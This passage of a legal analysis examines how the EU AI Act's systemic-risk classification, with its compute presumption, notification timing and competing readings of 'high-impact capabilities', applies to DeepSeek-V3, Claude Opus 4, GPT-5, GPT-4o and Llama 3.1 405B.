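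The Commission's rules for counting computation do not change this. A provider must include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data it later discards, but not the computation used to train another model whose outputs the new model learns from. DeepSeek used outputs of an internal reasoning model to refine V3, so V3's total would include the computation used to generate those outputs but not the computation used to train the reasoning model. In any case, the final stages of training used little computation compared with the main run.

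No presumption applies, so whether V3 had high-impact capabilities depends on how it compared with the most advanced models. On the scale that Hobbhahn and colleagues built, V3 was well above GPT-4o and well below o1-preview, which had been released three months earlier. V3 therefore qualified at launch if GPT-4o was the least capable model in the leading group, but not if o1-preview was. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an illustrative cut-off for February 2025, two months after V3 came out.

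DeepSeek's next release, the reasoning model R1, complicates the case. DeepSeek published it in January 2025 after further training the base version of V3. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch's index, only three points below OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training took about a twentieth of the chip time V3 had needed.

In the Commission's view, R1 is probably part of V3's lifecycle rather than a new model, because the same provider developed it from the same large pre-training run. On the placement reading, V3's result from December 2024 would then also apply to R1, even if that result was "not advanced enough". On the entry-only reading, the improvement counts, and there is a good argument that V3 and R1 together entered the upper tier in January 2025. This case closely resembles model Y in the invented example, except that the upgrade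 came after four weeks instead of a year.

Under the notification-date reading, there is no date at which to judge V3, because DeepSeek has no duty to notify the Commission of a model below the threshold. V3 would therefore stay outside the systemic-risk category without DeepSeek having broken any rule.

V3's status also matters to companies that retrain it. Anyone who uses more than a third of its original training compute to do so, about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, becomes the provider of the modified model. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities. A European company could therefore become the provider of a model with systemic risk at a total of 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold, because of how V3 compared with rival models in the winter of 2024–25.

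### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 72 days before the cut-off date of 2 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after it. The models are similar in age and kind, but their compliance dates under the transition rule are about two years apart.

Anthropic has not published the training compute of Claude Opus 4. Epoch estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model of early 2024. Anthropic is unlikely to have used less a year later on a much stronger model, particularly since the Commission counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including reinforcement learning after the main run. The presumption therefore very likely applies to Claude Opus 4, but this is an inference based on an estimate for an earlier model.

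At launch, Claude Opus 4 was ahead of its main rivals in programming and behind some of them in other areas. In Anthropic's comparison, it solved 72.5% of a set of real software problems, against 69.1% for OpenAI's o3, but o3 scored higher on difficult science questions, 83.3% against 79.6%. Hobbhahn and colleagues named Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day, as a realistic borderline model for July 2025. A threshold at that level would include Claude Opus 4. Only a very narrow definition of the most advanced models, such as the single best model on a general index, would exclude it.

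Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an improved version of Claude Opus 4, on 5 August 2025. If both came from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as the same model, and Anthropic would also have until August 2027 to bring the improved version into compliance. If Opus 4.1 came from a new run, the duties would have applied on the day of release. Customers cannot tell whether a new version came from a new run, and companies seldom disclose it.

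GPT-5 raises the same question. OpenAI has not published its training compute, which is very likely above 10^25 FLOP, or said whether it used a new pre-training run for the model. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on the run behind an earlier model, it could argue that GPT-5 was on the market before the cut-off and therefore has until 2027 to comply. This argument follows from the Commission's definition, but the Commission would be unlikely to welcome it for a model that OpenAI sold under a new name as a major advance.

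If GPT-5 is a new model, its initial status is simple to judge, because it was in the upper tier on both its launch date and its notification date, which fell within days of each other. The European Commission expected a notification by 16 August because OpenAI had trained the model by 2 August and meant to launch it afterwards. GPT-5 was ahead of the earlier models on Epoch's index, and its Pro version still led in October 2025. By June 2026 the leading model was about 12 points ahead of GPT-5, and by November 2026 about 24.

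On the continuous reading, GPT-5 would not count as having high-impact capabilities in late 2026, even if the leading group were wider. A threshold low enough to include a model with about 150 points would be so low that even GPT-5.4 Nano would almost reach it.

### The results compared

Each cell in the last four columns gives the outcome of the capability test at release, in December 2026, and in August 2027, in that order. "In" means the model counts as having high-impact capabilities. For the four older models, the resulting duties for providers start only in August 2027. A question mark means the outcome depends on how wide the leading group is. A dagger means the outcome could change to "out" if only the frontier since 2 August 2025 counted.

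The presumption has its own column because it applies regardless of whether a model would meet the capability test. The table evaluates each model as it was at release, without later upgrades, and assumes that the frontier does not fall before August 2027.

| Model | Presumed under Article 51(2) | Placement | Notification date | Continuous | Entry-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Probably (outside estimate) | In, in, in † | Out, out, out | In, out, out | In, in, in † |
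| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes (disclosed figure) | In?, in?, in? † | Out, out, out | In?, out, out | In?, in?, in? † |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No (estimate from disclosed figures) | In?, in?, in? † | Out, out, out | In?, out, out | In?, in?, in? † |
| Claude Opus 4 | Very likely (no figure) | In?, in?, in? | Out, open, open | In?, out, out | In?, in?, in? |
| GPT-5 | Very likely (no figure) | In, in, in | In, in, in | In, out, out | In, in, in |

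Claude Opus 4 is "open" on the notification-date reading because the result depends on when Anthropic notifies the Commission. If Anthropic notified voluntarily in August 2025, the model was probably still among the most advanced, but it will be far behind if Anthropic waits until 2027. The date makes no difference for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, because both had fallen well behind before their providers could notify.

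The placement and entry-only columns are identical, as they were for model X, because the table ignores upgrades. If the table included R1, DeepSeek's entry-only result would be more clearly "in", but its placement result would still be uncertain.

In the continuous column, none of these five models would have exposed its provider to a fine for breaching the extra duties if judged by capability alone. The four older models lost their status before August 2027, when those duties begin for them. GPT-5's provider had the duties from the start, but rivals had overtaken the model by 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin imposing fines, and the Commission plans to fine providers that are not fully compliant on or after that date. This is a one-off effect of the starting dates, since later leading models can bring fines from launch. Supporters of continuous assessment should still find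 this awkward, because it would be strange for the legislators to give providers two years to prepare for duties that would end within that period.

Under the placement reading, by contrast, OpenAI's extra duties for GPT-4o would begin more than three years after launch, long after the model had ceased to be remarkable. OpenAI would then have to evaluate the model, assess its systemic risks and protect it against theft, with no procedure for showing that these duties had become pointless. Most of what makes the duties useful, above all testing before release, is no longer possible for such a model.

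### Late rebuttals

The compute presumption will probably determine, at least at first, whether most of these models are treated as having high-impact capabilities. Four of the five are probably above 10^25 FLOP, so their providers have to start by assuming the models are in the upper tier. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove the presumption for Llama 3.1 405B and, if Epoch's estimate is roughly right, for GPT-4o. It might not remove it for the other two, whose compute nobody outside the companies knows.

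Providers can rebut the presumption, and older models have an advantage because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. If OpenAI first notifies the Commission about GPT-4o in spring 2027, the Commission will compare it with the models of spring 2027, and OpenAI should easily rebut the presumption. Meta could do the same for Llama 3.1 405B, and Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.

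On the placement reading, OpenAI's model in such a case would be compared with the models available when it launched, and OpenAI would lose. The presumption puts the burden of acting on the provider, but the choice of reading still determines whether acting would help.

The Commission may not have considered old models when it chose the date of notification. Article 111(3) allows providers to wait, although the Commission could object that they should not benefit from doing so. A provider that relies on the published guidelines would have a reasonable complaint if the Commission changed the test during the transition period.

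Timing also matters because the extra duties continue until the Commission accepts a provider's arguments. A provider that notifies in spring might have its answer before the duties begin, but one that notifies on the last day of the transition period would have to comply while it waits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose arguments fail has the duties from the moment the model meets the compute threshold. GPT-4o met it in 2024 at the latest, so the transition rule must take precedence, or OpenAI would have been in breach before the Act existed.

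GPT-5 does not have this advantage. OpenAI had to notify the Commission and present any arguments in August 2025, when the model was at the frontier and an argument about its capabilities would have failed. Neither the Act nor the guidelines let OpenAI make that argument again now that rivals are ahead. In August 2027, Claude Opus 4 could therefore be free of the extra duties while GPT-5 still has them, even though the two launched 77 days apart and both will be far behind the frontier by then.

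This difference seems to serve no purpose. It arises because a transition rule postpones notification and the guidelines tie the comparison to notification. A general right to reassessment would remove the difference, because OpenAI could then make the same argument in 2027 as its competitors. Without that right, OpenAI's best argument is that high-impact capabilities are judged continuously, but to rely on it OpenAI would have to stop complying with duties that the presumption still supports.

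The choice of reading matters more directly for DeepSeek-V3. There is no presumption and no notification, so whether the model is in the upper tier depends on which date a court picks and how many models it counts as most advanced. If it is not, the Commission could still designate it. The scientific panel that can alert the AI Office to such models has 60 members and, according to the European Commission, had held its first meeting by early August 2026. But a panel with limited time would probably start with newer and stronger open models.

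The AI Office has apparently formed a working view of which companies provide models with systemic risk. Mätzler reports that when the Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, these providers received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. A company such as OpenAI would receive those questions because of its newest models under any of the readings, so the requests do not show whether the AI Office still counts older, overtaken models as having systemic risk.

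### Models that are no longer on sale

By December 2026, newer models had replaced all five as their makers' main products, but a replaced model can remain available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but still offered it to developers who pay to use it in their own products. Anthropic had told developers that it would not retire Claude Opus 4 before May 2026, and OpenAI kept offering GPT-5 to developers after moving ChatGPT to later versions. The status of each of these models still matters as long as any customer in the EU can use it.

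The question would mostly stop mattering if a provider withdrew a model that runs only on its own servers. If OpenAI switches GPT-4o off before August 2027, nobody can misuse it after that, and there will be no new incidents to report. As worded, Article 111(3) covers any provider whose model was on the market before the cut-off, even if the model has since been withdrawn, but the Commission would have little reason to insist on evaluating it. For many providers, retiring an old model may be cheaper than rebutting the presumption.

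This has three limits. First, OpenAI has had duties for GPT-5 since its launch, and withdrawing the model would not excuse a breach that was still going on when the Commission's power to fine began. Second, a provider might stop selling a model but keep using it internally. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others. Third, if a newer product comes from the same pre-training run, the Commission may consider the old model still on sale in an improved form.

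The weights of a retired model can also still be stolen. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The duty to protect a model with systemic risk applies, where appropriate, along its "entire model lifecycle", which the Commission describes as covering development, market availability and use. Stored weights fit none of these well, although a thief could run them as easily as weights still in service. On the placement and entry-only readings, a court might have to decide whether the security duty continues after the provider stops offering the model.

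Withdrawing Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 from the market is barely possible, because downloaded copies remain after the original page disappears. Uploading a model to a public site from which people in the EU can download it counts as placing it on the market. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data through its chatbot, but people in Italy could still run the published weights on their own machines. Even if Meta and DeepSeek stopped distributing their models, they would still need to know in August 2027 whether the law requires them to track serious incidents involving copies they no longer control.
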